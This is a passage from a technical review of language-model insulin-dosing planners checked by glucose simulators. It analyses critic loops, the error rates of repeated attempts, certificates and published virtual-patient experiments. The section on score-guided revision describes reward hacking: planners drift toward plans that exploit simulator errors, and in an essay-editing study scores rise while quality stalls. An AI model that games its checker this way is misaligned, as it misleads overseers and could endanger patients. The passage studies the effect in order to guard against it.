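| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

When GPT-4 checked its own answers, its results got worse in three of the four tasks. The largest drop was in graph colouring, where it rejected 96% of correct answers. In insulin dosing, accepting an incorrect plan is more dangerous than rejecting a correct one. Self-checking raised the success rate only in Blocksworld, and even there GPT-4 accepted 19% of the incorrect plans.

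Stechly and colleagues conclude that the detail of the feedback matters little, because asking the same question again until a sound checker accepts the answer gives most of the benefit. In Blocksworld, however, the model solved 87% of the problems when feedback named the first error, against 68% with 15 fresh attempts. A day of insulin dosing is more like Blocksworld than the Game of 24 in that early actions change what later ones do. Detailed feedback may therefore help more in dosing than the overall result suggests.

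Other researchers are more optimistic about self-critique. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, a language model writes notes on its failures and uses them in the next attempt. Reflexion's developers reported improvements in every variant they tried. Kambhampati replies in the essay *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that many such claims come from tasks with no formal test of correctness, and that in others an external simulator did the checking. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) reports that specific feedback from an external checker occasionally fixes a nearly correct plan but doesn't reliably produce good plans. The paper then describes training a specialist model on plans that VAL accepted. If the checker were a patient simulator, every plan it wrongly accepted would become a training example.

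GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these experiments don't show how well current models check their own work. But even a language model that reasoned perfectly would need an external check on dosing, because reasoning can't replace a model of the patient.

### Soundness relative to a model

Kambhampati and colleagues allow simulators as critics, and write that a plan accepted by VAL is "guaranteed correct by its model". The qualification "by its model" makes no difference in Blocksworld, because the rules given to VAL define the blocks' world completely. It matters for a glucose simulator, whose equations only approximate a real body.

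The simulator check can be sound in the computing sense if the software solves the equations accurately and applies the acceptance rule correctly. A pass then establishes that the day will meet the rule, provided that the patient's glucose follows these equations, with these parameters and this starting state, and the patient carries out the plan as written.

A passed simulation supports a claim about the patient only if the simulator's error is limited at every moment. If simulated glucose never drops below 85 mg/dL, real glucose stays above 70 as long as the simulator never overestimates it by 15 or more. An average error doesn't set such a limit. Suppose a simulator is wrong by 10 mg/dL for 23 hours of a day and by 40 for the remaining hour. Its root-mean-square error, the usual measure of typical error, is about 13 mg/dL, similar to the error that Banerjee and Gupta report for replayed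 patient data. If simulated glucose is 85 during the hour with the larger error, the patient's real glucose could be 45.

Kambhampati and colleagues compare their critics to the reviewers of a NASA mission plan, who can at best issue "no objection" certificates, each from their own point of view. A pass in a glucose simulator is likewise only a "no objection" to the plan's glucose curve. It doesn't clear the plan on ketones, a blocked tube or anything else outside the simulator's equations.

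### The effect of repeated attempts

Any real check makes two kinds of error: it passes some unsafe plans and rejects some safe ones. Suppose that a proposed plan is safe with probability 0.4, that an unsafe plan passes with probability 0.10, and that the check rejects a safe plan with probability 0.05. These figures are invented for illustration. One attempt has three possible outcomes:

- a safe plan passes: 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38
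- an unsafe plan passes: 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06
- the plan fails: 1 − 0.38 − 0.06 = 0.56

The loop reaches a second attempt only if the first plan fails, so the second attempt adds 0.56 × 0.06 to the probability of carrying out an unsafe plan. A third adds 0.56² × 0.06, and so on. Over N attempts, the sum is

P(unsafe plan carried out) = (0.06 / 0.44) × (1 − 0.56^N)

where 0.44 is the probability that a plan passes, safe or not. The probability of reaching the fallback is 0.56^N.

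| Attempts allowed | Unsafe plan carried out | Safe plan carried out | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 59.3% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 11.2% | 71.2% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 81.6% | 5.5% |
| No limit | 13.6% | 86.4% | 0% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the matching formula for correct answers, with 0.38 in place of 0.06. In both cases the ratio is fixed, so 13.6% of the plans that pass are unsafe however many attempts the loop allows. Extra attempts turn fallbacks into accepted plans, and 13.6% of those plans are unsafe too.

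Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad an unsafe plan is compared with a fallback. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) scores a correct result as 1, no result as 0 and a wrong result that passes as a loss of some chosen size. With the figures above, the expected score is positive only if that loss is below 0.38/0.06, or about 6.3. If an unsafe day of insulin is more than 6.3 times as bad as a safe one is good, the best number of attempts is zero, assuming the fallback is harmless.

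A better checker can lower the share of unsafe plans among those accepted, which more attempts cannot do. If only 1% of unsafe plans passed instead of 10%, that share would fall from 13.6% to about 1.6%. A check can also become stricter by rejecting more safe plans along with the unsafe ones. If it passes 2% of unsafe plans but rejects half of the safe ones, about 5.7% of accepted plans are unsafe, but the loop ends in the fallback after two attempts 62% of the time.

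### Easy days and hard days

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together. In Iyengar's mathematics example, a small language model, Llama 3 8B, solves an average test problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right for 96% of problems. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

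Repeated attempts are more dangerous when requests vary in difficulty. Suppose that half of all requests are easy, such as a normal working day, and the planner's proposals for them are safe with probability 0.7. The other half are hard, such as a long hike after a late meal, and the probability is 0.1. The average is still 0.4, and the check has the same error rates as before. With one attempt, 6% of requests still end in an unsafe plan. With no limit on attempts, 26% do, instead of 13.6%, because most easy requests pass early and the later attempts go mainly to hard ones. The unsafe share of accepted plans rises from 13.6% at the first attempt to 23% at the second and 33% at the third.

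Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in computer code. They let language models retry programming problems until the code passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger hidden set to find wrong code that had passed. Problems that needed more attempts were harder and produced more false passes. When wrong code was penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing. The same pattern appears in the dosing example. If an unsafe plan counts four times as much as a safe one, the expected value is positive for the first attempt but negative for the second, so the loop should stop after one. Under the independence assumption, the same weighting would have favoured unlimited attempts.

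A stronger planner helps, though its errors may be harder to catch. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a stronger model's code passes the basic tests, it is less likely to be wrong. Iyengar found that wrong answers from stronger models are more likely to pass, presumably because they are closer to being right. Both can be true. If a better planner is safe 80% of the time instead of 40%, but its unsafe plans pass with probability 0.20 instead of 0.10, a single attempt produces an unsafe plan that passes in 4% of cases instead of 6%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) supports a compatible theoretical conclusion, that how far a generate-and-check method falls short of the best possible depends jointly on the range of answers the generator can produce and the checker's error trade-off.

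Running the check twice on the same plan adds nothing if the simulator has no random element, because the result will be the same. Different checkers can also share a weakness. Three glucose simulators that use the same equations for digesting a meal could all miss the same late episode of low blood glucose. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

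### Revision guided by the score

So far, the check has only filtered plans. Using the score to guide revisions creates a further problem.

Suppose ten candidate plans would each bring a patient's glucose down to 65 mg/dL, breaking a rule that it must always stay above 70. The simulator's errors in predicting the lowest value are normally distributed and independent across plans, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. Each plan has a 31% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 97.5%. The plan with the best score has a predicted low of about 80 mg/dL on average, and its apparent safety margin is due entirely to simulator error. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, in which the option with the best estimate is often one whose estimate is too favourable.

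Score-guided revision can strengthen the selection for plans that benefit from simulator errors, because such plans no longer have to arise by chance. Suppose the simulator underestimates how much insulin lowers this patient's glucose at night, and a plan fails because of a low after lunch. The planner could cut the lunch bolus and accept higher glucose in the afternoon, or it could also add a correction at bedtime to bring the average back down. The second plan scores better in the simulator but causes a low at 3 am in the real patient. The planner can arrive at this plan without any information about the flaw, because the score favours plans that exploit it.

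*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies the effect in essay editing, where one language model rewrites an essay and another scores it. The scores can keep rising while readers see the quality stall or decline, even though neither model is trained during the process. The effect was weaker with GPT-4 than with the older GPT-3.5. Essay quality is much vaguer than a glucose curve, so the study supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be in dosing.

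Revision can also improve plans, as the Blocksworld results showed, and the two effects can occur together. In the first example, feedback might raise the probability of a safe second plan from 0.4 to 0.6, while the remaining unsafe plans fit the simulator's weaknesses better and pass with probability 0.3. After two attempts, safe plans would go ahead in 70% of cases instead of 59%, unsafe plans would go ahead in 12.7% instead of 9.4%, and the fallback would be used in 17% instead of 31%. A developer who looked only at the planner's success rate would see an improvement and miss the increase in unsafe plans.

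One remedy is to keep the final check separate from the feedback. The planner revises its plan against one simulator. The software then runs the finished plan once in a second simulator, built on different equations, and doesn't return the score to the planner. Stroebl and colleagues needed this separation to detect false passes, because if they had used the basic tests for both selection and evaluation, they would have counted the wrong code as correct. The separation protects less if the planner gets many tries at the second simulator, or if both simulators share the error.

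### Many simulated patients

A designer can also test the plan on many simulated patients, drawn at random from the range of parameters that this patient might have. A clean record then gives a statistical bound. If the plan fails for a fraction q of that range, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

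If a plan is run on n virtual patients without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 30 virtual patients and no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. With 300, it could be 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure.

*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) reports 300 three-day simulations of an insulin controller in which glucose always stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Patient parameters varied in 100 of the simulations, meals in another 100, and both in the remaining 100. The bound is therefore 1% for an equal mixture of the three conditions, but 3% for the most realistic one, in which patients and meals both vary.

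The bound applies only to patients drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Singh and colleagues varied three parameters by up to 30% in either direction, so the bound doesn't cover a patient whose insulin sensitivity has fallen by two-thirds during an illness. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty but don't correct any error in the shared equations.

The bound also holds only if the plan was fixed before the runs began. If the planner revises its plan until all 300 simulated patients pass, it has fitted the plan to those 300, and the final plan has to be tested on a new sample. Even with new samples, each extra attempt raises the chance that a bad plan passes. To keep 95% confidence over two attempts, the designer can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each, which raises the bound from 3/n to about 3.7/n.

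### Reachable sets and certificates

Sampling can miss a rare combination of parameters. Reachability analysis instead calculates a region that contains every state the patient could reach, given stated ranges for the parameters, the starting state and the meals. If no part of the region is unsafe, the plan is safe for every combination in those ranges.

In a simplified case, a person's glucose is between 140 and 150 mg/dL, allowing for sensor error, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 40 to 60. A correction of 1.5 units lowers glucose by 60 to 90, so it ends between 50 and 90. The check rejects this dose because the region extends below 70. One unit gives a region from 80 to 110, which the check accepts. A full glucose model requires the same calculation for several interacting quantities over many hours. The software usually has to round the region outwards at each step, which enlarges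 it, so a long plan may fail because of the rounding alone.

With a certificate, there is no need to calculate every path. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl, that decreases along every path towards a target. A barrier function marks the edge of a safe region. If we can prove that the system moves inwards or along the edge at every point on it, a path that starts inside can never leave.

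The glucose equation of the Bergman minimal model shows what such a proof has to establish. At 70 mg/dL with no meal arriving, glucose rises only if

p₁ × (G_b − 70) > 70 × X

where G_b is baseline glucose, p₁ is the rate at which glucose returns to it and X is the current action of insulin. With the values Singh and colleagues use, p₁ = 0.028 per minute and G_b = 80, X has to stay below 0.004 per minute. Above that, glucose keeps falling through 70 even with the pump off. A safe region therefore can't consist of a glucose range alone. It must also limit insulin action, and so the insulin in the blood that drives it.

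Their controller uses the glucose level to set how much insulin action to request, then converts that request into a target for blood insulin and the target into a pump rate. The request is zero when glucose is below 125 mg/dL and reaches its maximum at 180. The proof is by contradiction. If glucose ever reached the edge of the range, it would have to be moving inwards when it first got there, which is impossible because it would be arriving from inside the range. The result covers every patient within the stated parameter ranges and every meal up to a stated maximum rate of absorption, without sampling.

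The theorem holds only if six inequalities hold, and these look hard to satisfy. With the paper's average parameter values, the limit of 0.004 on stray insulin action and the slow natural decay of that action together restrict the request to changes of less than 0.0001 per minute in each minute. To offset a meal that adds 3 mg/dL of glucose per minute, the maximum request has to be at least 0.017. Glucose would therefore have to take almost three hours to climb from 125 to 180, but a meal can raise it much faster. Singh and colleagues state that their simulations satisfy the theorem's conditions, but they don't list the gains and error limits needed to confirm this. The clean simulation results may be due more to a well-behaved controller than to the proof.

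The controller estimates insulin action and blood insulin from glucose readings, and the proof also treats three standard deviations as an absolute limit on the error in those estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 0.3% exceed that limit, or nearly one of the 288 readings in a day.

Singh and colleagues also ran the controller on six virtual patients in a 13-variable simulator of the UVA/Padova type. Glucose never fell below 70, but with three meals a day it was above 180 6.6% of the time. The theorem rules out such highs in the three-variable model, where insulin goes straight into the blood. They leave open how to extend the proof to the larger simulator and how to handle delays in the sensor and under the skin.

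A certificate of this kind could still help a planner. Before running a simulation, the software could reject any plan whose meals exceed the proof's maximum. The proof would cover the pump's automatic response to any plan within its limits, so the designer wouldn't need a new proof for each one.

### A certificate learned by a neural network

Banerjee and Gupta also count how many of their plans are "guaranteed safe", using a neural network that learns a separate certificate for each plan. Their software fits the simulator to the patient, simulates the plan from the patient's current state and trains the network on the resulting path. The network's output V should combine the roles of a Lyapunov and a barrier function. Apart from being positive away from the set point and zero at it, V has to satisfy

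dV/dt + λV < 0

at every state in the safe set, for some positive number λ. This forces V to shrink over time. Training reduces the loss (dV/dt + λV − 0.01)², and if the loss reaches zero within 300 rounds, the paper counts the plan as guaranteed safe.

The inequality has to hold at every state in the set, but training tests it only at points along a simulated path. In a model with three variables, this path is a curve through a three-dimensional region. If the patient starts 10 mg/dL lower or digests lunch faster, the state leaves the curve, and a small training loss doesn't show that the inequality holds there.

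A proof needs an additional step to cover the gaps, and Banerjee and Gupta do not describe one. One option is to place test points throughout the region and calculate how quickly the left side of the inequality can change between them. If it can change by at most 0.002 for each mg/dL, and no state is more than 10 mg/dL from a test point, then a value below −0.02 at every test point guarantees a negative value everywhere. This example has one variable, but with three, a grid of 100 values for each needs a million points.

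The published loss is zero when dV/dt + λV equals +0.01, which is on the wrong side of the inequality, so a network trained to zero loss would slightly violate the condition at every training point. This may be a misprint, or a deliberate tolerance that still keeps V bounded. The listed conditions also don't require the set to exclude glucose below 70 mg/dL, so a patient could stay inside the set and still have dangerously low glucose.

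The results suggest that the certificate adds little to the simulation. In the harder scenarios, the best version of the system passed the simulator check 91.2% of the time and received a certificate 89.1% of the time. Under its plans, glucose was below 70 for an average of 3% of the day, which the acceptance rule allows. If the certified plans resemble that average, their certificates can't show that glucose always stays above 70 and must establish something weaker. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because the paper reports certificates for 93.5% of the 20 easier plans, which would be 18.7 plans.

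The paper's limitations section says that every plan that doesn't trigger the fallback is guaranteed safe because it has passed the check, but this guarantee holds only for the simulated patient. The risks section, by contrast, says that nobody can currently provide safety guarantees for language models, and that their use in treatment should wait until research on such guarantees matures.

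## Experiments on virtual patients with type 1 diabetes

Virtual patients let researchers test a language model's insulin doses without endangering anyone. In most of these experiments, the language model chooses a dose, the virtual patient receives it without anyone first checking it in a simulator, and the researchers measure the effect on glucose. The results show which unsafe doses a check would have to catch. Banerjee and Gupta tested the check itself most fully, with a simulator that could send an insulin plan back for revision.

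### Language models that dose without a check

Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Dynamic Treatment Planners?*, tested whether language models could run an insulin pump without training for the task. They used Simglucose with four virtual adults, four adolescents and four children. Every 15 minutes, the language model received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses as text and returned an infusion rate between 0 and 9 units per hour. The prompt set a target glucose range of 70 to 140 mg/dL. A run lasted 16 hours, but ended early if glucose fell below 40 or rose above 500 mg/dL. Each patient had 20 runs.

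The language models came from the open Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. For comparison, Luo and Zhu trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards it collects over many simulated runs. Their main measure is a normalised return, which adds up a glucose risk score over the run and scales it so that 100% means a full run with ideal control.

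The best language model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 62.8%, against 66.1% for the best trained network. The result depended heavily on the patients' age. In adults, whose glucose is the most stable in this simulator, models from both families with more than 1 billion parameters beat the network's 78.1%. In adolescents and children, no language model beat the network. Luo and Zhu picked the network from 16 trained versions by its score on the same test runs, and the language model from a range of sizes, so both overall scores are probably a little too high.

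Increasing model size beyond 7 billion parameters made no clear difference. The 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 scored 62.1% and 62.3%. Including basic facts about insulin in the prompt, such as its delayed effect, improved the results of both model families. Some randomness in word choice also improved them, which is awkward for a medical device because the same readings could then lead to different doses.

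Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer generally improved Llama 3's results but tended to worsen Qwen2.5's. With this prompt, the Qwen models gave more insulin, which raised time in range during stable periods but also caused more severe lows, so fewer virtual patients completed the 16 hours. When the prompt also asked the models to reason about meals, the smaller ones increased their doses further and did worse on every measure.

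In one printed example, a virtual nine-year-old has glucose at 164 mg/dL at 5 am and no recent insulin. From the simulator's own parameters, Luo and Zhu calculate a correct dose of about 2.4 units. Qwen2.5 7B misjudged the child's insulin sensitivity and calculated more than 30 units, or over 130 units per hour. It then cut its answer to 5 units per hour, which delivers 1.25 units over 15 minutes, less than the child needed. A dose limit would not have flagged this answer, even though the calculation behind it was badly wrong.

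In a second example, the same child ate at 5:30 and has received several insulin doses since, and glucose is in range. The 7B model estimates the child's daily insulin requirement at 99.6 units, almost six times the true figure. The 72B model estimates it more accurately but raises the infusion rate from 2.5 to 3 units per hour because glucose rose slightly between the last two readings. Its reasoning does not account for earlier insulin that has yet to act.

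Luo and Zhu sort the mistakes into four types: making arithmetic errors, ignoring earlier insulin and meals, choosing large doses in unclear situations, and giving answers that contradict the preceding reasoning. Ordinary code can do the arithmetic. A simulator should help most with ignored insulin, because it tracks every dose and projects glucose levels hours ahead, but this experiment did not test whether it helps.

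Sarkar instead trained language models for the task. A reinforcement-learning controller first learned to dose virtual patients, and two 8-billion-parameter models then learned to imitate its choices. In virtual adults, the better model reportedly outperformed the controller, with 73.5% time in range against 69.1% and extreme glucose levels in 1.6% of cases against 2.8%. Sarkar suggests that turning doses into text smooths out the controller's most extreme decisions. In adolescents, time in range was 64.3%, below the 70.2% of conventional dosing with announced meals. These results add little to the evidence because the note describes them as synthesised.

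### The 2024 version of the loop

In their 2024 paper on CPS-LLM, Banerjee and colleagues compared three ways of choosing meal boluses. One virtual patient ate 218 meals of 7 to 50 g of carbohydrate, with earlier insulin taken half an hour to three hours before the meal. A controller similar to Control-IQ, the algorithm in Tandem's insulin pumps, adjusted the basal insulin. The boluses came from a standard bolus calculator, from an untuned Llama 2 7B combined with Google's Bard chatbot, or from CPS-LLM, which combined a fine-tuned Llama 2 with Bard in the same way.

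CPS-LLM was the safest method. The untuned model caused more hypoglycaemia than any other, including the standard calculator. These results support fine-tuning but provide little evidence about simulator checks, because the system only warned the user about an unsafe plan and did not prompt the language model for another. The 218 meals also test how well the method handles different meals, but not how well it handles different people.

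### Three kinds of disrupted day

Banerjee and Gupta added the revision step in 2025. They wrote 102 "open-world" requests, about situations that the day's plan had not allowed for, divided equally among three types:

- a new action, such as 30 minutes of interval training within the next hour when glucose is already down to 85 mg/dL
- changed physiology, such as planning meals and exercise in the sixth week of pregnancy
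- a broken plan, such as wanting a quarter of a half-pound tiramisu at 6 pm

Another 20 "closed-world" requests concerned ordinary days, such as three meals on a trip to Chicago.

The acceptance rule does not test everything that some users ask for. The tiramisu user wants glucose to stay below 180 mg/dL, and the pregnant user wants more than 70% time in range. The rule limits only low glucose, so a plan could pass even if glucose stayed at 250 mg/dL all evening.

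In the exercise request, the user also gives a strange value for her carbohydrate ratio, 0.36. If that means grams per unit, as elsewhere in the paper, the meal formula yields about 19 units for a 7 g snack that should get none. That dose would be just below the 20-unit level at which Banerjee and Gupta flag boluses as implausible.

### A planner made of two language models

The full system plans with two language models. Software first fits three insulin coefficients to the patient's recent data. The coefficients differed between 10 pump users and 24 pregnant women, which Banerjee and Gupta take as evidence that the system can adapt to changed physiology. A fine-tuned Llama 2 uses the coefficients to write a forecast of insulin on board, and Bard then turns the forecast and the user's request into a plan. A second version replaces Llama 2 with Phi 2, a small Microsoft model.

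Banerjee and Gupta generated 20,000 fine-tuning examples from the simulator. The one they print gives 40 values of insulin on board over 400 seconds as the input and the coefficient that produced them, 0.015, as the answer. They also gave the chat model worked questions about the Bergman model, a step they call physics contextualisation. One question is how much of a 2-unit bolus is still on board after 30 minutes, given three coefficients, and the answer supplied is 1.2 units.

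It is odd to use a language model for the forecast, because three short differential equations define the curve and ordinary code can solve them almost exactly. The fine-tuned model in the 2024 system was off by about 6% on average. The printed training example also covers less than seven minutes, but insulin acts for hours.

The plan then went through the two-round simulator check described earlier, with time below range and the number of user actions as feedback.

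### Pass rates with and without each part

The table gives the share of plans that passed, for models on their own, for the two full systems, and for the Llama 2 system with one part removed at a time.

| Planner | Ordinary days (20) | Disrupted days (102) | User actions per disrupted day |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 20% | 14.7% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 25% | 30.4% | 8 |
| Llama 2 alone | 50% | 40.2% | 9 |
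| Full system with Phi 2 | 90% | 69.6% | 6 |
| Full system with Llama 2 | 100% | 91.2% | 6 |
| Llama 2 system without the simulator check | 75% | 61.8% | 6 |
| Llama 2 system without feedback on the number of actions | 100% | 87.2% | 8 |
| Llama 2 system without fine-tuning | 100% | 39.2% | 7 |
| Llama 2 system without physics contextualisation | 85% | 81.4% | 10 |

The full system with Llama 2 found a passing plan on 93 of the 102 disrupted days, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 84% to 95%. All 20 plans for the ordinary days passed, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to nearly 14%. Producing a new plan took 62 seconds on average.

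Surprisingly, Llama 2, from 2023, did best of the unaided models, and OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, did worst. On short bolus questions, such as the dose for 30 g of carbohydrate with a ratio of 5 and 3 units of insulin on board, o4-mini got 68% right and Llama 2 got 86%. A reasoning model should rarely get such simple arithmetic wrong. The 11-unit answer mentioned earlier, credited to o4-mini, is also nearly identical to one credited to Llama 2 the year before. The newer models' low scores may therefore reflect the test procedure more than the models.

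The ablations, in which Banerjee and Gupta remove one part at a time, are more informative. The version without the check is a sensible control because it keeps the same two rounds of revision, but with only the number of user actions as feedback. Removing the check lowered the result from 91.2% to 61.8%, a fall far too large to be due to chance. The result was only four plans lower without the feedback on the number of actions, which could easily be chance.

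On ordinary days, removing the check lowered the pass rate by 25 points, and removing the fine-tuning did not change it. On disrupted days, removing the check lowered it by 29 points and removing the fine-tuning lowered it by 52. Banerjee and Gupta write that removing the check hurts most, which is true only for ordinary days. They make this remark when reporting their results for the neural certificate, which follow the same pattern.

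Even so, the 52 points may overstate the value of fine-tuning. The system without it passed 39.2% of the time, almost the same as Llama 2 alone, so the check and the second round seemed to add nothing. This is probably because the untuned Llama 2 cannot write the insulin forecast. In the 2024 tests, it answered such a request with meaningless numbers. If the same happened here, Bard had to plan with a useless forecast, and the ablation compared a good forecast with a bad one. A fairer test would leave the forecast out or take it from an equation solver.

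### Revision or a second chance

Some of the improvement comes from trying again. The Llama 2 system needed no revision prompt on 67% of the disrupted days, or about 68 of them. Since 93 days ended with a passing plan, revision led to a passing plan on about 25 of the other 34, or 74%. If the second plans had passed at the same rate as the first, that number would have been about 23.

These figures therefore don't show that the planner used the score. It may have, because days on which the first plan fails are probably harder than average, and a blind second attempt would then succeed less than 67% of the time. Comparing feedback of the score with a bare request to try again would settle this. In the Blocksworld experiments described earlier, fresh attempts and specific feedback both helped, but specific feedback helped more.

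The comparison with unaided models has the same problem if, as it appears, those models had one attempt each. If Llama 2 alone had made two attempts, each with an independent 40.2% chance of passing, and the simulator had kept any plan that passed, 64% of the days would have ended with a passing plan without fine-tuning or feedback. The real figure would be lower because attempts at the same request tend to fail together.

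Two other results don't fit the loop as described. Disrupted days needed an average of 0.81 revision prompts, but 67% of days needed none. The rest must have averaged about 2.5, more than a two-round limit allows. The count may include reminders of forgotten context, or requests to shorten a plan that was already safe.

The Phi 2 system found a passing plan on 69.6% of disrupted days and shut down the automation on 11.2%. The rules of the loop require a shutdown on every day without a passing plan, so about 19% of days are unaccounted for. The Llama 2 figures add up, apart from rounding (91.2% passed and 8.4% ended in a shutdown). The shutdown rates may come from a separate set of runs. If they don't, the Phi 2 system let through plans that had failed the check.

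### What the 91% measures

The system uses simulation to decide whether to accept a plan, and the experiment uses the same kind of simulation to measure how safe the system's plans are. The 91.2% is therefore the share of requests for which the system found a plan that passed its own simulator's check. The experiment cannot detect false acceptances, because every accepted plan counts as safe by definition.

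The training data also came from the simulator. Fine-tuning therefore taught Llama 2 how insulin behaves in the same equations that were later used to check its plans, so part of the gain may reflect closer agreement with those equations. Insulin may act differently in a real patient. Banerjee and Gupta could have tested for this by rerunning the accepted plans in a simulator with different equations, or at least with different patient parameters.

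The paper names one virtual patient for its simulated data and does not report how many patients' parameters were used for the 102 requests. If only a few were used, the confidence interval of 84% to 95% is too narrow to apply to people with diabetes in general, because it treats the requests as independent.

Another weakness is that the feedback was typed by hand. A person who passes on a score may also rephrase the request or hint at a solution, and an automatic loop would do neither. Banerjee and Gupta also did not test o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash in the loop. They fine-tuned older, smaller models because their computing resources were limited. It is therefore unclear how much a simulator check would help a planner that makes fewer mistakes.

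### Lower set points and more correction insulin

Banerjee and Gupta also compare the accepted plans with days on which a person managed the pump's settings and boluses.

| | Person, ordinary days | Language model without the check, ordinary days | Full system, disrupted days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 78.2% | 81.2% | 81% |
| Time below range | 4.4% | 8.8% | 3% |
| Correction insulin | 5.4 units | 5.6 units | 11.6 units |
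| Average set point | 105 mg/dL | 100 mg/dL | 75 mg/dL |

The columns are hard to compare because the full system was tested on different simulated days from the other two. In the first two columns, the language model doubled the time below range while slightly increasing time in range, which illustrates why a planner needs a check for low blood glucose.

The average set point of 75 mg/dL is the most worrying figure. The MiniMed 670G accepts no target below 120 mg/dL, and the Loop user described by Banerjee and colleagues kept to 90 for most of the day. A target of 75 is only 5 mg/dL above the threshold for hypoglycaemia, which is less than half the simulator's typical error of 11 to 13 mg/dL on past data. If the reported spread of 13 mg/dL is a standard deviation, a plan one standard deviation below the average had a target of 62 mg/dL, which is hypoglycaemic. The filter for implausible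 plans would not have caught it, because it flags only set points below 20.

The pregnancy requests may explain part of this, since clinicians aim for lower glucose in pregnancy. But a third of the requests were about new actions such as exercise, and users normally raise their glucose target before exercising.

A lower set point also increases each correction bolus. With a sensitivity factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, as in the sample plan, a target 30 mg/dL lower adds 0.6 units to every correction. It would take about ten corrections a day to account for the extra 6.2 units, so the planner must have been using more insulin for other reasons too. (The paper doesn't say whether 11.6 units is a daily total or a single dose. A daily total is more plausible, because at this sensitivity a single dose of 11.6 units would lower glucose by 580 mg/dL.)

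Banerjee and Gupta present these differences as evidence that the system discovers new actions. They don't explain how a much lower target and twice as much correction insulin could reduce the time glucose spends below 70 mg/dL. The plans may have included more snacks, or the simulated controller may never have received the new set points, which are missing from the paper's list of simulator inputs. If it didn't receive them, the 3% would be the result for a gentler plan than the one given to the user. Publishing the simulated set point with each glucose curve would show which explanation is right.

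### Stated limitations and related work

Banerjee and Gupta list two limitations besides the needless shutdowns and missing safety guarantees discussed earlier. They did not measure quality of life, although a safe plan can still keep people from living normally, and many users already avoid exercise because managing their glucose takes work. They also say they have not quantified the extra work of prompting the model repeatedly. They presumably mean the user's time and effort, since they do report the number of revision prompts.

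No one seems to have published an independent replication or a version of the loop with a newer planner. The code is public, but Google retired the Bard name in early 2024, so the original set-up would be difficult to recreate.

*From Prediction to Intervention* (2026) includes a baseline agent that uses a related loop to change what a person eats but not their insulin. The software first simulates the original meal. A language model then proposes a change, and a set of rules rejects unsuitable meals before they reach the simulator. For the remaining meals, the simulator predicts how far and for how long glucose will rise over the next two hours. The agent stops once the area under that rise is at least 10% smaller than for the original meal.

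The agent can make a limited number of simulator calls, and if it uses them all, it returns the best options found so far. That is reasonable for meal suggestions, where a small improvement is better than none. In insulin dosing, however, every plan found might be unsafe, so the loop needs a separate fallback. Meals that fail the rules also don't use any simulator calls, so an agent that kept proposing unsuitable meals could go on indefinitely.

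### Tests with 2026 models

Li and colleagues tested much newer models but did not let them try out a plan before acting. Their 212 tasks each cover 72 hours and include cancelled meals, exercise, illness, leaking infusion sites and faulty sensors. The language models made a decision every hour, plus up to six more a day when something happened, while OpenAPS, the open-source controller, made one every 15 minutes. None of the controllers received notice of meals or other events.

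| Controller | Overall score (out of 100) | Time between 72 and 144 mg/dL | Low-glucose score (100 = no lows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 54.6% | 97.3 |
| OpenAPS | 71.2 | 51.6% | 96.5 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 70.6 | 49.1% | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 68.6 | 45.0% | 97.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2 | 43.6% | 96.7 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 66.3 | 41.0% | 96.8 |
| Conventional dosing | 61.2 | 33.8% | 94.5 |

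All five language models had slightly better low-glucose scores than OpenAPS, by the equivalent of at most about 0.2 percentage points of time below 70 mg/dL. The heavy overdosing that Luo and Zhu found in small models from 2024 is not apparent here. This may be partly because the software supplied an estimate of insulin on board with every decision. The simulator and prompts were also different.

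The ranking depends on how often each controller acts. When OpenAPS made only one decision an hour, its score fell to 63.2, below all five language models. Its score rose steadily as the interval shortened from four hours to 15 minutes. In practice such controllers usually act every five minutes, and at that rate OpenAPS might well beat Claude Opus 5.5. Conventional dosing was at an even greater disadvantage, because it cannot calculate a meal bolus unless the meal is reported. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the overall scores, and they list the gap between their simulator and real physiology as a limitation.

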